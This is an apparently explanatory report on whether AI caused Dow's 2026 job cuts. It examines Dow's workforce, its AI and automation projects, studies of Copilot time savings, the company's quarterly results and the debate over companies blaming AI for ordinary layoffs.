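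Gibbons names technology as a third cause of the industry's layoffs, along with overbuilding and Chinese competition. The article's evidence is that chemical companies have needed fewer and fewer workers for the same output since 1990. Most of that decline happened long before companies could use language models in their offices, so it is much better evidence that automation in general caused layoffs than that AI did. Gibbons also points out that Dow, Westlake and Eastman were still laying people off in 2026 after their profits had risen again, but Dow had decided on its cuts in January, before the recovery.

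The comparison includes too few companies to estimate what Dow would have done without AI. It also probably exaggerates how much a typical chemical company was cutting, because companies that cut thousands of jobs make the news more than those that kept their staff through the downturn. Companies' stated reasons are also unreliable. Evonik could describe its cuts as a response to the crisis while expecting software to take over some of the work, and Dow could mention AI while saving most of the money in other ways.

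## What work can AI and automation take over at Dow?

AI can account for part of Dow's job cuts only if it can do work that Dow's own employees were doing. Such work is most likely to be in offices, because many people there read, check and pass on documents. The plants have less of it, since control systems took over much of the routine work decades ago and contractors do a lot of the maintenance. Dow and its software supplier Microsoft have described several uses of AI and the savings they hoped for, but not how much Dow saved.

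### How many people do each kind of work?

Dow's work falls roughly into plant operation, maintenance, research, sales and technical service, and office functions such as finance, procurement, logistics, legal work, IT and human resources. Dow's yearly environmental and social report, the *2025 INtersections Progress Report*, breaks down its worldwide staff by region and contract type, but not by function.

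The closest substitute covers only the United States, where large employers must report their staff to the government by job category. Dow's *Employer Information Report (EEO-1 Component 1)* gives these figures for late December 2024:

| Job category | US employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 6,073 | 35% |
| Technicians | 4,185 | 24% |
| Operatives | 3,615 | 21% |
| Managers and executives | 1,813 | 10% |
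| Administrative support | 836 | 5% |
| Craft workers | 636 | 4% |
| Sales workers | 249 | 1% |
| Labourers and service workers | 32 | Less than 1% |
| **Total** | **17,439** | **100%** |

The categories match Dow's functions only loosely. Professionals include chemists, plant engineers, accountants, lawyers and programmers. Operatives run equipment, craft workers include electricians and mechanics, and technicians may work in a laboratory or a plant. About half of the US staff are managers, professionals, clerks or salespeople, who probably do much of their work at a computer.

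If administrative support made up the same 5% of Dow's staff worldwide, the company would have about 1,700 such jobs, so automating all of them would not account for the 4,500 job cuts. That share may be higher in other countries, but most of the cuts almost certainly had to come from better-paid office jobs or from the plants.

Dow's spending gives another rough guide. In 2025 it spent $752 million on research and $1,392 million on selling and administration, according to edgar.tools, a website that collects figures from company filings. Its wages and benefits came to $5,658 million, so at most 38% of that could have come from those two budgets. Dow presumably counts most of the rest as production cost, which includes pay for plant workers but can also include pay for planners, buyers and engineers who work at desks.

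Contractors also do a large share of the work, and the 4,500 figure does not include them. Dow hires other firms for work such as scaffolding, welding, packaging, loading, railcar maintenance and routine IT. It says it lacks complete information on how many contractors it uses, but its injury statistics allow an estimate. Dow recorded 50 injuries to contractors in 2025, at a rate of 0.17 per 200,000 hours worked. That implies almost 60 million hours, or about 29,000 people working full-time. The same method gives about 38,000 employees, somewhat more than Dow had, so the contractor estimate may also be a little high.

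AI or a new machine that saves labour at Dow may therefore replace work done by people who were never on Dow's payroll. In that case, Dow still saves money but eliminates none of the 4,500 roles.

### Plant operation

A chemical plant runs mostly under automatic control. Sensors measure temperature, pressure and flow, and a computer adjusts valves and heaters to keep each one near its target. Operators watch the process from a control room, deal with alarms, take samples and walk through the plant looking for leaks.

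AI can improve on this by learning from past data which settings produce the most ethylene for the least fuel. Most of the benefit is lower spending on energy and raw materials. An operator still has to be there, and staffing one control-room post for all 168 hours of the week takes four or five employees. Software that takes over a fifth of the operator's tasks eliminates none of those jobs unless Dow can combine posts or leave one empty. Carter said in January that the programme would not affect Dow's commitment to safe and reliable operations, which limits how far Dow can reduce the number of operators on each shift.

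Dow nevertheless expects large savings from its plants. In April 2026 Carter told analysts that work at the large sites would bring more than $400 million of the $1.3 billion in productivity improvements (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Dow Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Dow had begun assessing about a quarter of these sites and had found about $80 million a year at the first one. The improvements Carter listed were in production yields, the use of plant capacity, maintenance productivity, energy efficiency and spending on outside firms. Of these, only maintenance productivity clearly involves the time of Dow's own employees, so nearly a third of the productivity target may depend little on cutting Dow's payroll, with or without AI.

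### The long decline in labour per tonne

Petrochemical companies have long been learning to manage with fewer people. The US industry employed 46% fewer workers in 2025 than in 1990, while the country's capacity to make polyethylene rose by 136%, according to federal data that the analyst Trey Cowan shared with Gibbons. Polyethylene capacity per petrochemical worker therefore rose to about 4.4 times its 1990 level.

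These figures somewhat overstate the productivity gain. The count of workers covers the whole petrochemical industry, while the capacity figure covers one fast-growing product. Companies also moved work to contractors, whom the government may count in another industry. A larger plant needs fewer workers per tonne even if its technology is no better, because operators in one control room can run a big unit almost as easily as a small one.

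Gibbons also cites a much smaller decline, from 985,000 workers in February 2000 to 898,000 in August 2026, or about 9%. The article calls them petrochemical workers, but the figures come from the official series for all chemical manufacturing, including medicines, so they are a poor guide to a company like Dow.

Nearly all of this decline came before language models, so Dow would probably have needed fewer people over time even without recent AI. But a fall of 46% in 35 years is only about 1.7% a year, which would be roughly 600 jobs at a company of Dow's size. At that pace, Dow would take almost eight years to cut the 13% of its workforce that it planned to cut in about two. Ordinary technical progress therefore explains only a small part of the January cut, and the rest must have another cause, such as the downturn, fewer layers of management or AI.

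### Maintenance, drones and robots

Every few years, the owner of a large chemical plant shuts it down for a turnaround, a planned overhaul in which workers open, inspect and repair equipment they can't reach while it is running. Before anyone can inspect the upper wall of a tall vessel, a crew has to build scaffolding around or inside it and later take it down. The scaffolding can cost more than the inspection, and the plant may produce nothing in the meantime.

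Fitterling told analysts in January that Dow was avoiding much of this cost by sending in drones and crawlers fitted with cameras. A crawler is a small vehicle that can climb along a pipe or vessel wall. An inspector watches the pictures from a safe place, and Dow needs scaffolding only where it finds something to repair. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's transcript, he calls this "traditional AI", although a remote-controlled camera needs no AI. Software that searches the pictures for cracks or rust does use AI, but a kind that existed well before language models.

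Because Dow hires outside firms to build its scaffolding, this technology saves money without removing many of Dow's own roles. It may also save some inspectors' time.

Fitterling also said Dow had not "really started" to combine AI with robotics, though he thought it would at some point. Dow evidently did not have robots ready to replace many of its mechanics in January 2026. Most maintenance is physical work in places that differ from one job to the next, such as replacing a seal on a pump or welding a pipe. AI can help a mechanic find the right manual, order a part or plan the job, but a person still has to do the physical work.

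### Legal work and research

Fitterling's clearest examples of recent AI came from the legal department, including patent research. Before Dow spends years developing a new plastic, it has to check whether another company has already patented it. A keyword search misses patents that describe the same material in other words and returns many irrelevant ones. A language model can search by meaning, summarise what each patent covers and compare it with Dow's idea. A specialist then reads the few closest patents instead of several hundred.

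The other example was discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A large company may have to review hundreds of thousands of emails and files, and lawyers charge for reading them. Software has helped with this for years. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns to rank the rest. A language model can work from written instructions instead, and can explain why it picked a document.

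Fitterling said there was "a big cost savings there", but companies often pay outside law firms for discovery, so the savings may come mainly from smaller legal bills. Dow's own legal department can be only a small part of its staff, so even a large gain there would explain few of the 4,500 cuts.

Research employs more people, and AI can help them find earlier experiments, read scientific papers and guess which recipes are worth trying. According to Microsoft (2024), Radhika Tawade, an innovation specialist at Dow, used to spend hours gathering data and reading reports, and said Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had shortened this work. But somebody still has to make the material, test it and check whether it runs on a customer's machines. Dow also wants to grow, so it could use the time saved to develop more products and keep the same number of chemists.

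### Sales and technical service

Fitterling promised to keep "boots on the ground" close to customers in sales, technical service and application development, where Dow's staff help customers design products that use its materials. He said Dow would look at whether these staff were in the right countries, automate some of the work that supports them and give them better data.

This suggests that Dow saw AI mainly as an aid to its salespeople. The jobs at risk are those of the support staff who prepare quotations, look up deliveries or answer routine questions. Carter said in April that pilot projects with digital sales tools had improved the size and quality of new business opportunities, and counted this as growth. Some salespeople could still lose their jobs if Dow moved their positions to faster-growing markets, but that would not require AI.

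### Office work and the data hub

When a customer orders a truckload of solvent, a customer service employee copies the order from an email into the ordering system, someone in finance checks the customer's credit, a planner finds the stock, a logistics employee books a truck, and an accounts clerk sends the invoice. At each handoff, the order may wait in a queue, and the next person may have to retype information or ask what it means.

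Dow can save labour here without any technology by dropping steps, such as credit checks on customers who have always paid. It can also write fixed rules, such as one that books the usual truck whenever a regular order arrives. A language model is most useful for orders that don't fit the rules, which until recently a person had to read, such as an email asking to change half of last week's order and deliver the rest to a new address.

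Dow had begun this work by April, when Carter reported that the company was redesigning the whole chain from forecasting demand to delivering the product, and using technology to simplify it. Carter did not say how much of that technology was AI.

AI tools also need reliable data that they can access. In a large company, a customer's address may be in one system, the contract in another and the freight cost in a third, each with a different name for the same customer. Dow built what Fitterling called an "intelligent data hub" to bring such information together. Building the hub is mostly ordinary database work, but adding AI lets employees ask questions in plain English and get answers without waiting for an analyst. Microsoft, which supplied the technology, says Dow also taught employees to manage data and use AI tools as part of the project.

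The table below sorts Fitterling's examples by whether they need recent AI, meaning language models and similar systems.

| Example | What Dow saves | Does it need recent AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent research | Specialists' time, search fees | Yes, for searching by meaning and summarising |
| Legal discovery | Lawyers' time, outside legal bills | Partly; older AI can rank documents |
| Removing handoffs | Time of clerks, planners and managers | Often not; sometimes for emails and unusual cases |
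| Data hub with AI on top | Time spent finding and comparing data | Yes for questions in plain English; no for the hub |
| Drones and crawlers | Scaffolding, time out of production | No |

Removing handoffs could probably reduce Dow's own jobs the most, because it affects the most departments. It is also the example where AI's effect is hardest to separate from the effect of simpler rules and fewer steps.

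### The freight invoice project

The best-documented AI project at Dow checks what the company pays to ship its products. Dow spends several billion dollars a year on outbound freight and sends up to 4,000 shipments a day, according to Microsoft's *AI impact at Dow*. Some invoices run to 20 pages and include charges for delays, refrigeration or extra services, so employees struggled to tell whether Dow was overpaying. Microsoft sells the software and published the story as advertising for it, so these figures and the favourable account warrant some caution.

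Dow and Microsoft chose the task at a workshop in August 2024. Brennen Cage, a Microsoft engineer, built a first version in less than 48 hours and loaded eight months of charges for 43,000 shipments. The tool soon found a surcharge of $30,000 instead of the usual $5,000, and some charges that had risen tenfold.

The system has two AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks. One monitors incoming email for PDF invoices, turns each one into structured data and checks it for errors. The other lets employees investigate suspicious charges by asking questions in ordinary language. Recent AI is most useful for reading the PDFs, which made up about 20% of the invoices, or more than 100,000 a year. Once the charges are in a table, a simple rule can compare them with the contract.

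Dow expected to save "millions" of dollars on shipping in the first year after it extended the system to all types of transport worldwide. Melanie Kalmar, Dow's chief information officer, said that even a 1% improvement would be worth a lot. A 1% saving on $1 billion of freight is $10 million. But Kalmar also said that Dow still had to deliver the savings and trace them in its results.

Almost all of that money would come from haulage companies that had overcharged Dow, and the saving in labour looks small by comparison. If an employee needed ten minutes to check each PDF, checking 100,000 would take about 17,000 hours, the work of eight or nine people. Dow probably didn't check every invoice that carefully before, so the agents may have done a lot of extra checking and replaced even fewer people.

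Dow's supply chain team had identified over 100 possible uses for agents in logistics and operations, though only the one agent was working on its own at the time. Microsoft reported that Copilot, which helps with emails, documents and meetings, had spread from a few hundred Dow employees to 20% of the workforce by November 2024. That would be about 7,000 people. Microsoft quoted employees who were pleased with Copilot but did not measure how much time they saved.

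### How much time do office workers save?

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Microsoft's Copilot at 66 other companies, in which researchers randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers would get the tool. In the second half of the six-month trial, workers who used it spent two hours less on email each week, which is 5% of a 40-hour week. They also worked less outside normal hours. The researchers found no change in the number or mix of tasks people did. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, but the random assignment and the use of recorded activity make this much stronger evidence than the praise from Dow's employees.

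The British government got a similar result with a weaker method. Its Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months and asked them how much time it saved (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). The average answer was 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. People can easily misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and the trial had no comparison group.

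*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied how chatbots affected pay and working hours. It linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting and customer support. Users saved about 3% of their working time on average. The effect on pay and recorded hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out an average change of more than 1%.

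These savings are modest and come a few minutes at a time. If ten accountants each save two hours a week, they save half of one person's working week, but Dow can cut a position only if it rearranges their work, which may be hard if they cover different countries or know different tax rules. The accountants may also use the time to check more invoices, answer customers faster or go home earlier.

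However, Dow was unusually well placed to turn saved time into job cuts, because it was reorganising whole departments and had promised investors lower costs. A manager who has to run a team with 13% fewer people can use AI to do some of the remaining work, even if nobody would have cut a job because of AI alone. The Danish study mostly covers workplaces that were not going through this kind of reorganisation, so its finding of almost no effect on hours may not apply to Dow.

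The studies also tested the tools of 2023 and 2024, which mostly helped one person write, search or summarise. Later agents can handle more of a process without someone directing each step, and Dow's programme runs to the end of 2028, long enough to use them. Tools that arrive in 2027 could help Dow meet its target and justify some of the later job cuts. But Dow had already made about 55% of the cuts by July 2026. AI can justify those cuts only if it could already do the work or Dow expected that it soon would.

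## How were the cuts carried out, and what happened when profits returned?

By late July 2026, Dow had carried out more than half of the 4,500 job cuts. Nearly all the severance it had booked by then fell in the second quarter, when it made a profit of $802 million after losing $445 million in the first. Dow kept cutting jobs despite the profit and the higher plastics prices caused by war in the Middle East.

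### The first half of the year

Dow recorded only $27 million of severance for Transform to Outperform in the first quarter, then $445 million in the second, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Dow presumably spent the first months choosing which positions to cut. Employees in Midland and in Freeport, Texas, received notices in June, but Dow declined to say how many jobs each site would lose.

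Dow had about 32,800 employees at the end of June, 1,800 fewer than six months earlier. On 23 July Karen Carter, who had become chief executive that month, told analysts that Dow had "implemented" about 55% of the role reductions, or roughly 2,500. Some of the fall in headcount came from earlier programmes, because Dow was still finishing the 1,500 cuts from January 2025 and had just closed its siloxanes plant in Barry, Wales. New hires also offset some departures, but unless Dow hired a lot of people, fewer than 2,500 had left under the new programme by the end of June.

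Dow had also paid only $18 million in severance by then, enough for 100 to 135 people at the average it budgeted in January. This is limited evidence of how many jobs had been cut, because Dow pays severance slowly. In 2025 it had paid $16 million by the end of June, five months after announcing that year's first cuts. By "implemented", Carter most likely meant that Dow had abolished the positions and told the people in them, some of whom were still working out their notice.

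A company can book severance before anyone leaves, once it expects to pay and can estimate the amount. By June, Dow had booked $472 million, or 59% to 79% of its severance budget, which probably covered some people beyond the 55%. Dow expected to pay $405 million of what it still owed within a year and $49 million later. Some of the later payments may be for Europe, where consultations can delay layoffs.

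### Which jobs did Dow cut?

Dow booked all the severance to its corporate accounts instead of dividing it among its three segments, so the charge does not show which businesses lost the most people. Neither Carter nor Jeff Tate named a department or country on the July call, which Benzinga transcribed.

Tate said the savings from a smaller workforce would appear in selling and administrative expenses and in other costs, "especially in cost of goods sold". That category covers the plants as well as some desk jobs, which suggests the cuts went beyond head office and sales, but Tate did not say how many plant operators or mechanics they included.

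It is also unclear how much work Dow moved. In January Carter said Dow would change where work gets done, which could mean replacing a clerk in Midland with one in a country where wages are lower. But Dow's headcount is a worldwide total that doesn't change when a job moves between countries, so a fall of 1,800 means Dow did more than relocate its own positions.

Moving work to contractors would lower the headcount even if the amount of work stayed the same. Carter listed lower spending on outside firms among the improvements at the plants, which makes a large shift to contractors there unlikely. Dow could still have outsourced accounting or IT work.

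### Progress towards the $2 billion

The programme was ahead of schedule by July. The table compares Dow's earlier plans with what Carter told analysts on the call.

| Measure | Earlier plan | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the first half of 2026 | $100 million | $190 million |
| Gain in all of 2026 | $500 million | About $700 million |
| Gain in 2026 including Dow's other savings and growth measures | About $1.1 billion | More than $1.3 billion |
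| Role reductions | 4,500 | 4,500, of which about 55% implemented |
| Large sites | 18 | Six completed |

Dow raised its savings target for 2026, according to Reuters' *Dow beats profit estimates on higher polyethylene prices, boosts savings target* (2026). It still expected $2 billion overall, but with more of it coming in the first year. It also kept the number of job cuts at 4,500.

Carter gave two dates for reaching the full $2 billion. The prepared remarks said "the end of next year", meaning 2027, which would be earlier than January's plan, in which the last $300 million arrived in 2028. Later in the call, Carter said "by 2028". Both can be true if Dow finishes the work in late 2027 and gets the first full year of benefit in 2028. In that case, Dow may not have moved up the end of the programme, since it had always planned to finish most of the spending by then.

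To reach $700 million for the year, Dow needed about $510 million in the second half. Carter expected job cuts already made to provide more than $200 million of this, the largest figure given for any item, and the six large sites to provide about $50 million. Roughly half would have to come from other sources, such as better pricing, new sales, cheaper purchasing and further job cuts.

The savings at the plants looked slower. In April, Carter said Dow had found about $80 million a year at the first site. Three months later, six sites together were due to deliver about $50 million in half a year, or $100 million at a yearly rate. The later sites may have offered less, or the improvements may take time to install. Dow was still far from the more than $400 million a year it expected from its large sites.

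### Did the work change before the workforce?

At the end of July, Carter told Fortune that the programme was about changing the work before changing the workforce. AI can be the reason for a job cut if a new system has already taken over the tasks. If Dow cuts the job first, the remaining employees have to cope, and AI may only help them do so.

Dow's progress only partly fits Carter's description. On the July call, Carter said that teams across the company "are redesigning how work gets done", so the redesign was still under way when Dow had made 55% of the job cuts. Dow had finished only a third of the large sites, and it had been redesigning the chain from demand forecast to delivery since at least April.

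However, Dow can remove a layer of managers or an unnecessary approval step within weeks, and it may have started with departments where it could do this. If so, Carter's description could be accurate for those departments. Many of the early cuts would then have come from simpler management, while changes that depend on new software came later.

### Why profits returned

The recovery began with the war involving Iran, Israel and the United States. The war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to carry oil, gas and chemicals out of the Persian Gulf, so buyers in Asia and Europe could no longer count on those supplies. In its first-quarter release, Dow (2026) said that margins began to improve in March, although prices for the whole quarter were 7% lower than a year earlier.

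Dow gained in two ways. Plastic became scarcer, so customers paid more for it. Oil also became more expensive, which restored American ethane's cost advantage over naphtha after low oil prices had reduced it in 2025.

The American plant in the earlier example made a profit of $250 a tonne at a price of $900. If the price rises by 30% to $1,170 and costs stay at $650, its profit more than doubles to $520 a tonne, with the same staff and output. Prices in Dow's plastics segment rose by 30% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and its operating profit after depreciation rose from $71 million to $1,278 million.

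The war also hurt parts of Dow. The company sold less in Asia Pacific and in the region that includes Europe and the Middle East, and Sadara, its joint venture with the Saudi oil company Aramco, was shut down. Much of the first-quarter loss came from an adjustment of about $290 million to Dow's guarantee of Sadara's debts. Excluding this and other one-off items, Dow made a small operating profit that quarter.

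The table compares the second quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter and the same quarter of 2025, in millions of dollars.

| | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10,104 | 9,794 | 12,092 |
| Cost of sales | 9,521 | 9,154 | 9,925 |
| Research | 188 | 181 | 207 |
| Selling and administration | 347 | 417 | 535 |
| Restructuring and asset charges | 591 | 27 | 503 |
| Net result | –801 | –445 | 802 |
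| Operating EBITDA | 703 | 873 | 2,312 |

Dow reported a profit of $802 million after booking $445 million of severance. Its reported profit would have been higher if it had cut no jobs that quarter.

### Prices or savings?

Higher prices were by far the main reason for the recovery. Prices were 20% higher than a year earlier and volume was 1% lower, according to Dow's second-quarter release (Dow (2026)). On sales of $10.1 billion, a 20% increase is worth about $2 billion. Carter put the total benefit of Dow's savings and growth measures in the quarter at more than $300 million.

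Operating EBITDA rose by $1,609 million over the year. Even if the whole $300 million counted towards that increase, it would account for less than a fifth of it. Transform to Outperform brought in $190 million in the first half, so it can account for at most 12%. The job cuts produced only part of that $190 million, and probably very little, because Carter expected their main benefit in the second half.

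A rough calculation suggests that Dow might have made a loss without the price rise. If it had earned the same $703 million as a year earlier plus $300 million from its own measures, it would have had less than $200 million left after depreciation and interest. One-off costs of about $600 million, mostly severance, would have exceeded that amount.

Dow's profits would have been much the same if it had never started the programme, so the job cuts did not bring them back, and their return is not evidence that AI was paying off.

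### Why did office costs rise?

Selling and administrative expenses rose 54% from a year earlier in the second quarter, and 34% in the first half, to $952 million. This is where one would first expect to see savings from office job cuts. On the July call, JPMorgan analyst Jeff Zekauskas asked whether the increase was normal for a company whose savings programme was well under way.

Tate gave two reasons for the increase. Dow had spent money carrying out Transform to Outperform, and it had set aside more for performance-based pay because earnings were higher. Dow gave the same explanation in its quarterly filing and said that these costs outweighed the savings. Neither Tate nor the filing specified how much of the increase came from each. The increase does not include severance, which Dow reports on a separate line.

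The explanation is plausible, as research expenses also rose by 10% in the second quarter and Dow again cited performance pay. If so, high plastics prices hid the savings both by lifting profits far more than the savings did and by raising bonuses. Tate also did not say what the spending on the programme had bought. It could have gone to consultants, new software or something else, so it does not help to estimate how much Dow was investing in AI.

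Tate defended these expenses, saying they were close to 6% of sales and among the lowest in the industry. Selling and administration alone came to 4.4%, up from 3.4% a year earlier, so the 6% apparently included research. Tate expected the figure to fall in the second half.

Matthew DeYoe of Bank of America, who had asked in January where the savings would show up, said he had expected more progress in administrative and research costs. He asked whether any of these costs would fall in absolute terms. Carter listed the measures and their expected value, and Tate promised quarterly headcount figures, but neither said how much any particular expense would fall.

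DeYoe also asked what the plan would do for earnings if the market were as bad as in 2025. Carter answered that all of Dow's measures together would add about $3 billion to the $3.3 billion earned that year, for a total of a little over $6 billion. This is a clearer test of the plan than the quarterly results. If plastics prices return to their 2025 level and Dow still earns only $4 billion or $5 billion, it has either missed its target or lost the gains to other costs.

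### The third quarter

Dow expected the boom to fade. Carter forecast operating EBITDA of about $1.7 billion for the third quarter, down from $2.3 billion. (In the transcript, Tate gives a figure of $1 billion, which must be a mistake, since Carter repeated $1.7 billion several times and called it twice the first quarter's figure.) North American polyethylene prices had fallen by 15 cents a pound in June, or about $330 a tonne, but they might rise again because oil had gained $10 in the week of the call.

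In October, Dow (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $11.3 billion, up 13% from a year earlier. Adjusted earnings were 71 cents a share, above the 64 cents analysts had expected, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (*陶氏化学三季度利润大幅超预期 成本削减与价格上涨双驱动*, 2026). The site attributed the results to both cost cuts and war-related shortages.

The result was good, but only about half the second quarter's $1.44 a share. Operating profit after depreciation was $887 million, according to an October news summary carried on chemXplore's *Dow Q3 2025 Financial Results*. If depreciation stayed at the second quarter's level, operating EBITDA was roughly $1.55 billion, somewhat below Carter's July forecast. Dow's profits fell by almost half in three months while the savings programme was supposed to be accelerating, which again suggests that the market mattered far more than the programme.

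### Why keep cutting when business is good?

Dow sped up its cuts when profits returned, booking most of the severance in its best quarter for years and raising its savings goal for 2026. This suggests that losses were not its only reason for cutting jobs.

In June, Dow reversed a different cost-saving measure by restarting a cracker in Terneuzen, in the Netherlands, which had been idle since mid-2025. The plant can switch between raw materials, and it had become profitable to run again as the market improved. But Dow closed the Barry plant as planned, kept to its schedule for closing the Böhlen cracker, and continued with the job cuts. Its managers evidently saw the problem at Terneuzen as temporary and the other closures and job cuts as permanent changes.

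This is good evidence against a purely cyclical explanation, but Dow's actions in July are better evidence of why the cuts continued than of why they began. Dow chose the number 4,500 in January, before the war had raised its prices. The downturn could have prompted the programme, and Dow could then have continued because it had promised investors the savings and begun reorganising its departments, which would have been awkward to stop halfway.

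AI would be one reason to continue the cuts after profits returned. If software can process an order without a clerk, Dow saves the clerk's pay whether polyethylene sells for $900 or $1,170 a tonne. Cutting a manager whose approval isn't needed would also save money at either price. Dow sold almost as much in the second quarter as a year earlier, with a smaller workforce, but either better software or less bureaucracy could explain that.

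Dow also had reason to doubt that the higher profits would last. The war had temporarily taken supply off the market, but most of the plants that caused the glut still existed. When shipping recovers, prices could fall back towards their 2025 level. Carter said that earnings of about $6 billion in such a market would bring Dow roughly to break-even on free cash flow. Dow defines free cash flow as cash from operations minus investment in plants and equipment, before dividends. If Carter was using that definition, Dow needed the full savings just to pay for its investments in a bad year, and would have had to fund dividends from other sources.

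Dow's finances in the first half of 2026 were weaker than its second-quarter profit suggests. Free cash flow was $1,313 million, but about $1 billion of that came from Nova Chemicals, which had lost a lawsuit against Dow. The remaining $300 million or so did not cover the $505 million that Dow paid in dividends, although cash flow in the second quarter alone did.

Pressure from shareholders could have had the same effect. Dow had halved its dividend in 2025, and a company that abandons a savings plan as soon as prices rise may struggle to convince investors the next time it announces one. Dow showed no sign of cutting jobs to pay shareholders more right away. It left the quarterly dividend at the reduced level, and Tate said spare cash would first go to paying down debt and that he expected no share buybacks in 2026. But lower costs would make larger payments possible later.

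All three explanations predict that Dow would keep cutting, so the continued cuts give little reason to prefer AI to the other two. A better test would be whether the departments that lost people handle the same amount of work with new software, without Dow hiring replacements or contractors. If so, AI becomes a more likely explanation. Dow's total headcount cannot show this because it does not connect the jobs that were cut with the work that remained.

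## Do companies blame AI for ordinary job cuts, and does the charge fit Dow?

Some companies probably blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, although nobody has measured how many. The charge fits Dow only in part. Dow featured AI prominently in its announcement and never showed that AI could do the work of 4,500 people, but it never said that AI was the reason for the cuts.

### Why would a company blame AI?

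The term AI-washing echoes greenwashing, which means exaggerating what a company does for the environment. According to Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, people first used the term for companies that claimed to use AI but didn't. They now also apply it to layoffs.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, quotes the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on companies "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". Whether a company is AI-washing under this definition depends on what it would have done without AI. Suppose a company dismisses 100 clerks because it expects new software to do their work, and the software then fails. The company made a bad decision but was honest about its reason. The company would be AI-washing if it had already decided to dismiss the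 clerks because sales had fallen.

The usual motive is to please investors. A company that attributes job cuts to weak sales gives investors reason to expect it to earn less, so it may prefer to attribute them to new technology that could reduce its spending. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the New York Times that cutting jobs in anticipation of AI sends a "very investor-friendly message". J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Daily Upside that chief executives love AI-washing "because it makes them sound innovative".

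Blaming AI can also cover up managers' mistakes. In *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026), Martha Gimbel, head of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, points out that no chief executive will tell shareholders "I'm a really bad CEO". It is easier to say that the world is changing quickly.

These accounts of how managers think are plausible, but they come from outsiders and do not show that investors pay more for shares in companies that attribute job cuts to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said only that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it".

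### Why might a company play AI down?

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Rogelberg, 71% of Americans feared that AI would cause permanent job losses. A company that says software has replaced its staff therefore risks angering employees, customers and politicians. The remaining staff may also be less willing to help introduce tools that could replace them.

Amazon has changed its account of AI's role. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that AI would probably reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, but he later backed away from linking AI to layoffs. The day before Dow's announcement, Amazon announced 16,000 corporate job cuts and said AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions". Like Dow's managers, it spoke instead about removing layers and bureaucracy. Home Depot also denied that AI or automation was behind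 its decision to cut 800 roles.

Both denials may be true. Challenger thought Amazon's cut was due more to over-hiring and too many layers of management than to AI. But the denials show that companies don't always consider AI good publicity, so a company's silence about AI is only weak evidence that AI played no part.

A company may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Most analysts believe Amazon is cutting jobs to free up money for data centres, according to the New York Times. AI then causes the cuts without doing any of the employees' work. This explanation doesn't fit Dow well, because Dow announced no AI spending on anything like that scale.

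### Who made the charge, and did they mean Dow?

On 7 January, three weeks before Dow announced its cuts, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics said it suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (Fortune, 2026). It pointed out that US employers had attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, only 4.5% of the total, and 245,000 to market and economic conditions. These figures show that companies seldom cited AI in 2025, but not whether those that did were telling the truth.

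In January, Forrester wrote that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs did not have "mature, vetted AI applications" ready to fill the roles. Gownder put the share without such applications at nine out of ten, according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. That figure sounds like a rule of thumb, and some of those companies may have sincerely expected to have the AI soon. Forrester also predicted that employers would quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Rehiring people for the same work would be good evidence that AI had not replaced them.

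Altman agreed that there was "some AI washing" but also saw "some real displacement". He did not know what percentage of the layoffs were AI washing. OpenAI benefits when people believe that AI can do human work, so his admission that companies exaggerate is somewhat more credible than his claim about displacement.

Altman, Gimbel and the New York Times article did not mention Dow when they made the charge. A few days after Dow's announcement, an Associated Press story, which the Daily Herald ran as *Some companies tie AI to layoffs, but the reality is more complicated*, mentioned Dow but stopped short of accusing it. The story listed Dow with Amazon, Expedia and Pinterest as companies where it is hard to know whether AI was the real reason for the cuts or a message for Wall Street.

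The story quotes Karan Girotra, a management professor at Cornell University, who said "We just don't know" and was mainly sceptical about Amazon. Girotra argued that AI mostly lets individual employees finish their work earlier, and that an employer needs time to reorganise before it can manage with fewer people. But Girotra also thought AI might be leading companies to cut middle managers. Dow was removing layers of management, so AI may have played some part even in cuts that Dow described as reducing bureaucracy.

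The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, mentioned Dow's plan shortly before experts' warnings about AI-washing. The technology website The Biggish made the most direct accusation. Its *AI-washing* said that Amazon, Pinterest and Dow had all "cited AI as the driver" of their cuts and that most such companies lacked AI good enough to replace the roles. Dow had not called AI the driver of its cuts, and Amazon had said nearly the opposite.

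A commentator for Prof G Media made the same mistake in arguing that AI was already taking jobs, citing as proof that Dow had laid off 4,500 people and "said the reason is AI". Both sides of the debate therefore used Dow as an example because of a claim it had not made.

### How does Challenger, Gray & Christmas count AI job cuts?

Many of the figures in this debate come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023.

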